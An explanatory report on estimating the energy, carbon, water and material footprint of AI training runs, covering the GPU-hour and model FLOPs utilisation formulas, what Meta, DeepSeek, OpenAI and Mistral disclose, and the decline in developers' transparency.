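# Disclosure of AI training hardware, its utilisation and its energy use, and what environmental and material assessments do with it

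## What an estimate of a model's footprint needs to know

The environmental footprint of an AI model is the electricity, greenhouse gas, water and raw material that go into making and running it. People outside the companies involved cannot measure it directly, so they calculate it from which chips ran, for how many hours, how much power they drew, where they are located and how long the hardware lasts. Private companies hold most of these figures, and outsiders have to guess any that are missing. Training, the stage at which a developer builds the model, is especially hard to assess. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an openly released model and measure how much electricity it uses to produce an answer, but hardly anyone can afford to repeat the training of a large model to find out what it used.

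### What happens in the building

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. Software feeds the model text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, and shifts the parameters to improve the prediction slightly. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition of decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or *FLOP*, and a model's *training compute* is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. Chip speeds are given in FLOPs per second, which many writers shorten to FLOPS, so the abbreviations for the quantity and the rate differ only in the capital S.

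Training runs on *accelerators*, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). They are installed in servers, which are mounted in racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 accelerators in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. The building must then release the heat outdoors. Some sites evaporate water in a cooling tower, while others blow outside air over refrigerator coils and lose far less water. This is one reason why two data centres with the same chips can use very different amounts of water.

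The largest training runs use many of these racks for months. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, reports that xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 Nvidia accelerators at a site in Memphis, Tennessee, with a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts. It also reports that the largest runs last more than 100 days. Sites have since grown considerably. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks AI hardware through satellite images and permits. In November 2026, the largest site in its public database by computing power demand was in New Carlisle, Indiana, where the computing equipment alone draws 1,037 megawatts.

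### Who holds the figures, and who wants them

Three parties hold the data. The developer knows the model's size, how much text it was trained on, how many hours of chip time were used and how many attempts failed. The data-centre operator knows the building's cooling, its electricity contracts and when each chip is scrapped. The chipmaker knows what is in the chip and what it took to make it. Sometimes one company fills all three roles, as Google does with its own TPUs in its own buildings, but often they are split. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns the site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses.

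Even a developer that wants to publish everything may be unable to, because other companies hold some of the data. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) estimated the footprint of Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They could measure the power their own accelerators drew, at intervals of less than a second. They relied on Cirrascale, the company that hosts the machines, and its power supplier, Austin Energy, for the building's energy overhead, the carbon intensity of its electricity and the water used to generate it. They could only roughly approximate the impact of manufacturing the chips, because GPU makers do not disclose it.

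Researchers need the figures to estimate anything at all. Regulators and customers need them in a form that allows comparison. *Measuring what matters* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, urges regulators to define standard accounting procedures and customers to require emissions data from a vendor before they adopt its model. Households near a data centre have little use for a figure per model and want the totals for the site, which only the operator has. A cluster of this size is a large new load on a local grid; EPRI puts xAI's at 5% of the Memphis utility's peak demand. *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that nondisclosure agreements kept negotiations over a data centre in Boyce, Louisiana, from the public, and that residents objected when they learned of it.

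### How the calculation came together

Researchers developed the method in stages. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the electricity and carbon of training language models from measured chip power, but left out Google's TPUs because no public figure existed for their power draw. In 2022, Sasha Luccioni and co-workers assessed the open language model BLOOM and also counted the manufacture of the hardware and the power the cluster drew while idle. Others then estimated GPT-3's water use, and Google published an assessment of its TPUs from manufacture to disposal. Most recently, Falk, Kluge Corrêa and colleagues (2025) added metals. In *From FLOPs to Footprints*, they measured the elements in one Nvidia accelerator and worked out how much of each to attribute to a training run.

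These pieces form a chain of four calculations. Each one after the first uses the result of an earlier one, so an early error carries through to everything after it.

### From arithmetic to hardware time

The unit of hardware time is the *GPU-hour*: one accelerator occupied for one hour, whether or not it is working at full speed. (The name has stuck for TPUs and other accelerators too.) A chipmaker publishes the peak speed of its accelerator, but no real training run reaches it, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Model FLOPs utilisation*, or MFU, is the useful training FLOPs per second that a chip delivers, divided by its theoretical peak. Hence:

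GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak FLOPs per second × MFU × 3,600)

If the developer has not published the training compute, outsiders can approximate it as 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only the active parameters if the model doesn't use all of them on every token. If the developer has published the GPU-hours, the estimate needs neither the training compute nor the MFU.

### From hardware time to electricity

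An accelerator's *rated power*, or thermal design power (TDP), is the maximum sustained power its maker designed it to draw. Estimating training energy requires its average draw during training, which is a different number. The processors, memory and network equipment around the accelerator add to the load, as do the building's cooling and power supply. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) measures the building's share. It is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1 would mean no overhead.

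Electricity (kWh) = GPU-hours × average power per accelerator (kW) × server overhead × PUE

ITU gives the most common formula for training energy as power draw × time × utilisation rate. This works if the draw is the chip's rated power and the utilisation rate corrects it down to what the chip actually consumes. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) can't serve as that rate and belongs only in the conversion from FLOPs to hours. Falk and colleagues note that accelerators often run at or near maximum power even when their MFU is low, so multiplying rated power by MFU underestimates electricity use.

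### From electricity to carbon and water

*Carbon intensity* is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and it depends heavily on where the building is. ITU's examples are roughly 0.05 kilograms in France and 0.8 in Poland. Water is consumed both in cooling the building and at the power stations that supply it. *Water usage effectiveness* (WUE) measures the building's consumption in litres per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity, which is the electricity before the PUE is applied.

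Carbon = electricity × carbon intensity

Water = computing electricity × WUE + total electricity × water consumed per kWh generated

Some authors call the power stations' figure "off-site WUE" and add it to the building's own, so "WUE" without a qualifier may mean either the building's figure alone or the sum.

Carbon intensity can also be calculated in two ways. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance*, the 2015 rulebook that most companies follow when they report emissions from purchased electricity, distinguishes *location-based* emissions, which use the average mix of the local grid, from *market-based* emissions, which use the clean-power contracts and certificates a company has bought. A data centre on a coal-heavy grid can therefore report high location-based emissions and low market-based emissions for the same electricity. Companies that operate where such contracts exist have to report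 both. A draft revision of October 2025 would make companies match their contracts to their consumption hour by hour. Redburn, Burpee and Maynard, in *Proposed changes to the GHG Protocol scope 2 guidance*, expect the changes to take effect in 2027.

### From hardware time to a share of the hardware

Chips wear out or go out of date, and a training run uses up part of their life. *Service life* is how long an accelerator is in use before it fails or its owner retires it. If a run occupies a chip for a tenth of its service life, it carries a tenth of what it took to make the chip. Summed over all the chips, this gives a number of whole accelerators used up:

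Accelerators used up = GPU-hours ÷ service life in hours

Embodied impact or material footprint = accelerators used up × the figure for one accelerator

*Embodied impact* is the impact of making a piece of hardware, as opposed to running it. The figure for one accelerator should come from a *life-cycle assessment*, an account of a product's environmental impacts from mining to disposal. These assessments usually express raw material use as a single number, in kilograms of antimony-equivalent, which can be used to rank depletion but doesn't show which metals are involved. The *material footprint* of a piece of computing gives the mass of each element, such as copper or nickel, in the hardware attributed to it.

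No single party could fill in all the inputs, except a company that makes its own chips, buildings and models:

| Step | Figures needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute to GPU-hours | Parameters and tokens, or training compute; MFU | Developer |
| | Peak speed | Chipmaker (normally published) |
| GPU-hours to electricity | Average power draw | Developer or operator |
| | Server overhead, PUE | Operator |
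| Electricity to carbon and water | Location of the run | Developer and operator |
| | Carbon intensity, water used in generation | Electricity supplier |
| | Clean-power contracts, WUE | Operator |
| GPU-hours to hardware | Service life | Operator |
| | Embodied impact and elements per accelerator | Chipmaker |

### What counts as the model's, and what counts as disclosure

Two people can use identical inputs and reach different estimates because they chose different *system boundaries*, meaning what an estimate includes and leaves out. For a model, the most important boundary is between the *final training run*, the run or runs that produce the released model, and *development compute*, which covers the experiments, failed runs and ablations that precede it. (In an ablation, researchers remove one ingredient and retrain to see what it contributed.) ITU found that most assessments leave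 out the development phase. On the hardware side, Falk and colleagues count metals only in the accelerators and exclude the surrounding network, storage and cooling equipment, so their totals are lower bounds.

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) groups models by what their developers make public. *Direct disclosure* means that the developer published energy or emissions figures. *Indirect disclosure* means that it published only data from which others can estimate them, such as the training compute, or released the model's parameters. *No disclosure* means that it did neither, so no such estimate is possible.

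These labels describe the kind of information disclosed, not its quality. A developer that multiplies rated power by a national average carbon intensity and publishes the result has made a direct disclosure, but a developer that publishes only its GPU-hours, chip type and location may have told outsiders more. The indirect category is also broad. Released parameters let anyone measure the electricity the model uses to answer questions, and they give the parameter count in the first formula, but they don't reveal the training run's tokens, MFU, hours or power draw.

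## What developers publish about their training runs

Developers mostly choose what to publish about a training run, and they spread it across several kinds of document. Hardware details tend to appear in papers that engineers write for other engineers. Carbon figures, where they exist, are usually on the short summary page of an openly released model. The long documents that accompany the most capable commercial models deal mainly with safety testing and contain little about the run itself.

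### Where the information appears

A *model card* is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, training data and test results. Most openly released models have one on Hugging Face, the platform where most developers share them. Some cards include a paragraph on the training hardware, but many don't mention it. Hugging Face added a field for emissions in 2022, but *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.2% of repositories use it.

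A *technical report* is a longer paper in which the developer's staff explain how they designed and trained the model. Meta and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, both describe their computing clusters at length in theirs. These reports are the usual source for chip counts and MFU. They seldom cover electricity use unless their subject is environmental impact, as in the Olmo 3 study.

Developers of closed models, which customers can reach only through a company's own service, publish *system cards* instead. A system card can run to hundreds of pages, nearly all of them about what the model can do and how it might cause harm. The card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of a single model that Anthropic released in mid-2026, is typical, with less than a page on "Training data and process". In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, that section opens by listing the data sources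 as the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed in *Behold Mythos!*, its article on the release. In the card for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports results on several named hacking tests. OpenAI presents a new set of alignment evaluations in its card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

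EU law adds one more document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* is a form with tick-boxes for the size of each type of data, and for both audio and video OpenAI ticked "more than 1 million hours". A band with no upper limit is of little help to anyone who wants to estimate training compute from the amount of data. (A separate EU form asks about computing and energy, but it goes to regulators and not to the public.)

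Leading AI companies have said very little about their training hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium for different generations of model. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, found that neither company discloses which chips trained which model, or in what proportions, so outsiders can't look up the right rated power. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, drew up a timeline of the leading models and found that no developer had reported the training compute for any of them. Almost all of those from the past year also lacked an outside estimate.

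Blog posts provide some of the missing information. Companies use them to announce cloud partners, and Mistral, a French developer, used one to publish an environmental assessment of a single model. Annual sustainability reports cover the whole business, so their figures can't be attributed to one training run.

### Four disclosures, field by field

Developers that publish information about their training runs differ widely in how much they disclose, and Meta is among the most forthcoming. Its model card for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released in July 2024, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 accelerator, a rated power of 700 watts per chip, and location-based emissions of 8,930 tonnes. According to the technical report for the same model family, Meta used up to about 16,000 chips at once and reached an MFU of 38% to 43%.

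Meta continued the practice in its Llama 4 card of April 2025, which attributes 5 million GPU-hours to Llama 4 Scout, one of the two models. Luccioni and colleagues list Scout's training energy as 3,500 megawatt-hours, which is exactly 5 million hours at the rated 700 watts, so the figure was calculated from GPU-hours rather than measured. Scout's reported emissions of 1,354 tonnes work out to 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. This is close to the average for the US grid, so the total is almost no help in working out where Meta trained the model. For the two Llama 4 models together, Meta reported location-based emissions of 1,999 tonnes, and market-based emissions of zero because it buys enough clean electricity to match all of its consumption.

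DeepSeek's technical report for DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) gives no environmental figures but describes the hardware precisely. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules. Pre-training accounted for 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model can handle for 119,000, and post-training for 5,000. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and ablation experiments. Press coverage omitted this caveat when reporting the resulting cost of about 5.6 million dollars, which is the GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of two dollars each.

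According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open models from August 2025, both were trained on H100s. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million H100-hours, and the smaller took almost ten times fewer. The card omits the number of chips, their power draw and the location, but the hours are enough for a first estimate of energy use. The H100 and H800 are both rated at 700 watts, and at that power the accelerators alone would have used about 1,500 megawatt-hours for gpt-oss-120b, 2,000 for DeepSeek-V3 and 21,600 for Llama 3.1 405B.

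In July 2025, Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model that gave the impacts without the data behind them. The company made it with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, and two outside firms reviewed it. According to Mistral, by January 2025 the model had caused emissions of 20,400 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent, the consumption of 281,000 cubic metres of water, and resource depletion of 660 kilograms of antimony-equivalent. Mistral also gave marginal figures for a 400-token answer from its chatbot, about a page of text: 1.14 grams of CO₂-equivalent, 45 millilitres of water and 0.16 milligrams of antimony-equivalent. At that rate, about 18 billion answers would emit 20,400 tonnes.

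The 660 kilograms is the only metal-depletion figure in these four disclosures. It is expressed in antimony-equivalent, which is an index of depletion and not the mass of any material used. Mistral noted that no reliable life-cycle inventory of a GPU existed and that it had to estimate the impact of making the chips. That estimate matters a great deal for the metal figure, because the metals are in the hardware and not in the electricity.

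Mistral's system boundary also includes both training and use, which together account for 85.5% of the emissions and 91% of the water. Mistral doesn't separate the two, so outsiders can't get the training run's footprint from this assessment, and they have no GPU-hours from which to calculate it themselves. Mistral describes the period as 18 months of usage, but it released Large 2 only in July 2024, so some of that time must fall before the release.

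In the table a dash means that the developer gave no figure in the documents described above.

| Field | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H800 | Nvidia H100 | – |
| Chip count | Up to about 16,000 | 2,048 | – | – |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million | 2.1 million | – |
| MFU | 38–43% | – | – | – |
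| Electricity | Rated power only | – | – | – |
| Location | – | – | – | – |
| Emissions | 8,930 t location-based, 0 market-based | – | – | 20,400 t, training and use |
| Water | – | – | – | 281,000 m³, training and use |
| Metals | – | – | – | 660 kg antimony-equivalent, training and use |

None of the developers here gives the location of its training runs or reports measured electricity use. The missing location is a serious gap because emissions can depend more on the grid than on how much electricity a run uses. In Luccioni and colleagues' table of training footprints, BLOOM used about six times as much electricity as Google's T5 (520 megawatt-hours against 85.7) but emitted less (30 tonnes against 47).

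The same table contains a copying error. It lists Meta's first Llama 7B at 356 megawatt-hours and 14 tonnes, which would require a grid ten times cleaner than the one behind Llama 4. Meta's paper gives 36 megawatt-hours for Llama 7B. The 356 belongs to OPT-175B, a much larger model in the same list. Journalists can make the same mistake as these specialists in environmental disclosure, and a standard field in every model card would make it less likely.

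### How common disclosure is

Ríos and colleagues, who work with Hugging Face, carried out what they believe is the first systematic audit of training hardware across a large sample of open models. They took the 4,000 most downloaded models on the platform in early May 2026 and searched each one's model card, any linked paper and any GitHub repository. A program looked for words that point to a chipmaker, such as "Trainium" for Amazon. It accepted strong signals directly and passed text with weaker signals to a language model to judge. Of the 3,876 models in the results, 1,581 (41%) showed signs of Nvidia hardware, and at least 40% showed no sign of any chip.

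That 40% may overstate disclosure, because the audit treats a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence, and many cards mention CUDA only in the sample code for running the finished model. It could also be too low, since the search didn't cover company announcements, and Ríos and colleagues note that some information about Chinese chips appears only in Chinese-language announcements. Among the notable developers, only Zhipu AI documented using Huawei's Ascend accelerators. According to press reports, DeepSeek has also trained on them, but its model cards and technical reports don't mention it.

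A hit in this audit also reveals very little, because it identifies only the chipmaker. "Nvidia" could mean anything from the T4, rated at 70 watts, to the H200, rated at 700 watts. The audit did not consider any of the other fields in the table above.

For closed models, the evidence comes from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which lists training hardware for 38% of its models, according to Ríos and colleagues. Some of this information comes from third parties, so the share of models whose developers disclosed the hardware themselves must be lower. The research publisher Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's data, also reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models had no training compute figure, and that many of these were the newest leading models. The highest compute value in the database, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for GPT-6 Astra, is an outside estimate.

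Neither of these counts shows a trend. Luccioni and colleagues looked for one by sorting 754 notable models, from 2010 to the first quarter of 2025, into direct, indirect and no disclosure. From 2010 to 2018 no developer published energy or emissions directly, and 17% of models came with enough data for an indirect estimate. Disclosure then improved, and the share of models with direct figures peaked in 2022 before falling sharply. By early 2025 most new notable models were again in the "no disclosure" group.

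Disclosure has fallen from a peak of only 10%. The categories are also generous, since releasing a model's parameters counts as indirect disclosure. The record for training alone must therefore be worse than the chart shows.

Counting models gives an obscure research system the same weight as a product with millions of users, so Luccioni and colleagues also weighted the result by use. Of the 20 most used models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models, one had direct disclosure (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) and three had indirect disclosure (DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Nemo). Measured in tokens, 84% of use went through models with no disclosure, 14% through indirectly disclosed ones and 2% through Llama 3.3 70B. The share of all AI use without disclosure was probably higher than 84%, because OpenRouter's customers choose among many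 models, including open ones, while most of the public uses ChatGPT or Gemini directly. The figure is also a year and a half old.

### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a hundred yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The nine indicators about computing cover the compute of the final training run, the compute including research and development, the duration, the type and number of chips, the company that provided them, energy, carbon emissions, water, and how the developer divides its computing among its teams. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the research team gathered public information on the other six. Two people independently scored every indicator, agreeing 89% of the time, and each company could then contest its result.

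| Company | Flagship model | Computing indicators met, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 9 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 1 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 1 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 0 |
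| OpenAI | o3 | 0 |

Nine of the 13 companies named their computing provider, the only indicator that most of them met. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, were the only ones to disclose compute, energy and water for the final run. Ten companies disclosed nothing about environmental impact. Meta was the exception among the large American technology companies, disclosing the two emissions totals for Llama 4.

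A developer can earn a point in the Index without publishing a figure if it explains that it depends on another company for that figure and names the company. A developer can also publish useful figures without earning the point. The Index credits only IBM and Writer with disclosing compute for the final run, although Meta's model card for Llama 4 gives GPU-hours and the chip type. These are more useful for estimating electricity use than the total in FLOPs that earns the credit.

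The average score on all hundred indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two averages are largely not comparable, although press coverage treated the fall as a collapse in openness. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made others stricter, and they scored four companies for the first time, none of which did well. The computing indicators stayed largely the same, however, and on these AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, clearly went backwards. In 2024 it had disclosed training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours and emissions of up to 300 tonnes, but it disclosed none of these figures for its 2025 model.

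Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025. One company that declined told the team it was too busy.

### Does competition explain the decline?

Luccioni and colleagues place the turning point after 2022, when commercial and proprietary models became more common, and suggest that the launch of ChatGPT may have caused it. OpenAI published the model's size, training compute and type of chip in its 2020 GPT-3 paper. It withheld all three in the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

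If competition is the motive, a company should disclose more about the models it gives away than about those it sells, and the published record fits this. OpenAI published the GPU-hours for gpt-oss in the same year that it met none of the nine computing indicators for o3. Google reported emissions of about 1,248 tonnes for training its open Gemma models, as Luccioni and colleagues note, but disclosed nothing on the environmental impact of Gemini 2.5. Mistral published its assessment a year after releasing the model assessed, while its newer Medium 3 scored zero. Wan and colleagues add that developers disclose least about compute for the models with the highest estimated compute.

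The companies also disclose selectively. OpenAI met 80% of the indicators on how it reduces its model's risks and Anthropic met 60% of those on usage data, so neither lacks the staff to document its work. Training compute is different because it could show rivals how much money and hardware went into a model. Anyone who knows the electricity use and the type of chip can work out the GPU-hours, so a company that wants to keep its compute secret has a reason to keep its energy use secret too. That reason is weaker for water use, and for emissions when the location is unknown, because compute can't be calculated precisely from either.

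IBM and Writer look like counterexamples because they face plenty of competition and publish everything. Wan and colleagues conclude from differences like these that companies largely choose how much to disclose. That is true but incomplete, because IBM and Writer have less to hide. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at 10 million dollars, including 2 million for the final pre-training run, and no competitor will change its plans because of those figures. Business customers are also more likely than consumers to ask for such figures. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models.

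DeepSeek fits the theory less well, because competition seems to have encouraged it to disclose. The GPU-hours it reported were remarkably low, so publishing them was excellent advertising, and the news contributed to a record one-day loss in Nvidia's market value in January 2025. Competition may therefore affect which figures developers publish as much as how many. If they publish figures when these are flattering, the public record will make training appear to need less compute than it usually does.

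Some of the decline may reflect a change in who develops the models rather than in how much each developer discloses. The 754 models in the audit come from universities as well as companies, and companies have produced a growing share of the notable ones. Even if every developer had kept its old habits, the average would have fallen as the more open ones dropped out of the sample. Luccioni and colleagues don't separate this effect from changes in developers' behaviour. OpenAI and AI21 Labs did become more secretive, but two cases aren't enough to tell how much of the decline such changes explain.

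Other motives are possible. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street*, connect the silence with investors' fading interest in environmental, social and governance criteria. This could explain missing emissions figures, but not why companies also withhold parameter counts and chip types, which have nothing to do with climate policy. Chinese developers may be silent because US export controls make it delicate to say which chips they used and how they got them.

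Luccioni and colleagues accept that competition is the usual justification for withholding this information, but they do not think it is a good one. Food companies list ingredients and drug makers list side effects, they point out, and both industries remain competitive. The comparison is fair, but it supports a legal duty to disclose better than an appeal to goodwill. Food and drug companies publish because the law requires it of them and all their rivals, so none is put at a disadvantage, whereas an AI developer that disclosed first would have no such protection.

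Disclosing training compute should take companies little extra work, since Ritchie notes that they must already know it for regulatory reporting. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler 2026, written with Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina) compares this with what the companies' leaders have promised. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the public "deserves to know what is going on". In early December outsiders were still estimating the compute of both companies' models. They could not do so for every model, and Bachler puts the errors in their estimates at a factor of 30 or more.

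## From training compute to hardware time: why utilisation matters

Electricity use and hardware wear both depend on how long the chips ran. To estimate that time from a model's training compute, an outsider needs the model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). Most published MFUs for language models fall between about 20% and 55%, so estimates from the same compute can differ by a factor of nearly three. "Utilisation" also has several other meanings, and using the wrong one causes errors just as large.

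### What "utilisation" can mean

The simplest meaning of utilisation is allocation, the share of an owner's chips reserved for a job. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, an American developer, allocated chips to train its open model Beam. Reflection's scheduler gave the training job 64 of the 72 accelerators in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, which ran lower-priority work until something failed. The 6,144 accelerators that trained Beam must therefore have been in 96 racks that held 6,912.

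Nvidia's monitoring software shows busy time as "GPU utilisation", the share of time during which at least one program was running on the chip. This figure reads 100% even if that program uses a small part of the chip or is waiting for data. Administrators can use it to find unused chips, but not to tell how fast a model is training.

The relevant figure for electricity is power draw as a share of rated power. This can stay close to 100% while MFU is low, because MFU counts only the arithmetic that the model itself requires.

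One calculation can need several utilisation figures. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, assumed that accelerators deliver 27% of their peak speed during training, draw 100% of their rated power, and are in use for 50% of a three-year service life. These values are compatible because each is a fraction of something different. The reporting form they propose for developers has a single line for "hardware usage during training", explained only as a "ratio". A developer could enter busy time, power draw or the share of peak speed achieved (MFU).

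### How a busy chip reaches only 35%

A large language model doesn't fit in one chip's memory during training, so the software splits it across many chips, which must keep exchanging partial results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the overhead of this communication at about 10–15% on 64 GPUs. The software often also arranges groups of chips like an assembly line, where the later stages are idle until the first batch of text reaches them. The guide puts that loss at 15–25% for a line of four stages.

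These are rules of thumb, and good engineering can avoid much of the loss by making chips compute and communicate at the same time. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance did this, along with many smaller improvements, on 12,288 GPUs. ByteDance reached an MFU of 55.2%, 1.34 times the result with a standard open-source program, which implies about 41% for the standard program.

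A chip can also stall on its own, because its processor multiplies numbers faster than its memory can supply them. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that busy time can then stay high while MFU drops. Shortage of memory also lowers MFU because training software often saves space by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. The chip works hard during this recalculation, but the repeated arithmetic doesn't count towards MFU. Google DeepMind's paper on its model Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), calls the recalculation "an immense tax".

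The chips also work in step, so one slow chip can delay the rest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the Llama 3 family, describes how a single slow chip could hold back thousands of others. Throughput also varied by 1–2% over the day because the accelerators adjusted their speed in the midday heat. When a link between two chips failed, the programs using it often froze without reporting an error, and a chip running a frozen program still counts as busy.

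A failure can also force the entire job to restart from its last saved copy. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every 2.8 hours, although it spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. Reflection's run recovered from 103 interruptions in 21.9 days. The median time to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes, but the job then needed another 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed. It crashed again before fully recovering 19 times.

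### The two formulas

In the rule that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, the six is the approximate number of FLOPs per parameter per token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOPs. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, adding four more.

The rule closely matches the totals that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. For GPT-3, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs, against a listed 3.14 × 10²³. For PaLM, 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens give 2.53 × 10²⁴, against 2.5 × 10²⁴. Totals like these normally come from counting the operations in a model's design, so the match shows that the rule is a good shorthand for that count, but not how many operations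 the chips actually carried out.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Attention accounted for only about 2% of the FLOPs in Reflection's pre-training run, but it makes up 22% of the count in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), which tests a model of 8 billion parameters on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Attention can also be counted in more than one way. Each token attends only to the tokens before it, so half of the table that compares every token with every other goes unused. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that some software counts the whole table and some counts only the half that is used, so one run can have two MFUs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the choice would change the MFU by about a tenth.

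The rule uses only active parameters, which matters for *mixture-of-experts* models. These contain many parallel blocks called experts and send each token through a few of them. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, but only 23.4 billion are active for any one token, so using the total in the formula would overstate its training compute 21-fold.

The second formula converts that compute into GPU-hours by dividing it by the chip's peak speed and the MFU. The peak needs as much care as the MFU because a chip has a different peak for each number format. Most developers use the peak for BF16, a 16-bit format. Chips handle shorter formats faster, so a training run in four-bit numbers can have an MFU above 100% against the BF16 peak, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* points out. An MFU is safe to use only with the peak used to calculate it.

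### Published values

Even with a single number format, a run's utilisation depends on which peak it is measured against. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports that its H100s averaged 558 trillion FLOPs per second. That is 56% of the 989 trillion Nvidia advertises, but 70% of the 794.5 trillion the chip reaches in a test of pure matrix multiplication. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a family of Swiss open models, reports utilisation of 20–33% for its larger model. The paper notes that this understates the run's efficiency, because the supercomputer caps each module's power at 660 watts and the chips can't reach the nominal peak.

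Low utilisation also occurs outside huge clusters. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish models for legal text, reports median utilisation of about 19–21% for models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on H100s, even after excluding pauses for saving and testing. *EngGPT2* (2026), on an Italian open model, reports an average of 21% and a peak of 31%.

The period that an MFU covers matters more than any of this, because developers usually report the speed while training is running smoothly. Reflection gives 21% for its pre-training run at steady speed and 18% once the slow recovery after restarts is included. Neither figure covers the time when nothing was training. Reflection reports that it spent 77% of the time on steps it kept, a share it calls goodput. The formulas also give a lower MFU for the whole run. Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens make 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs,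 and 6,144 chips for 21.9 days make 3.2 million GPU-hours. With the peak that Reflection uses, 2,250 trillion FLOPs per second per chip, the MFU is about 13%. Using the headline 21% instead would give 2.0 million GPU-hours, about 60% of the actual number.

Beam is a severe case, but not the only one. The Apertus engineers found that, at least once, tokens processed per hour of elapsed time were roughly 30% below the sustained rate. Meta planned to train Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. At that figure, the disclosed 30.84 million GPU-hours imply a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of about 35%, compared with the 38–43% in the technical report.

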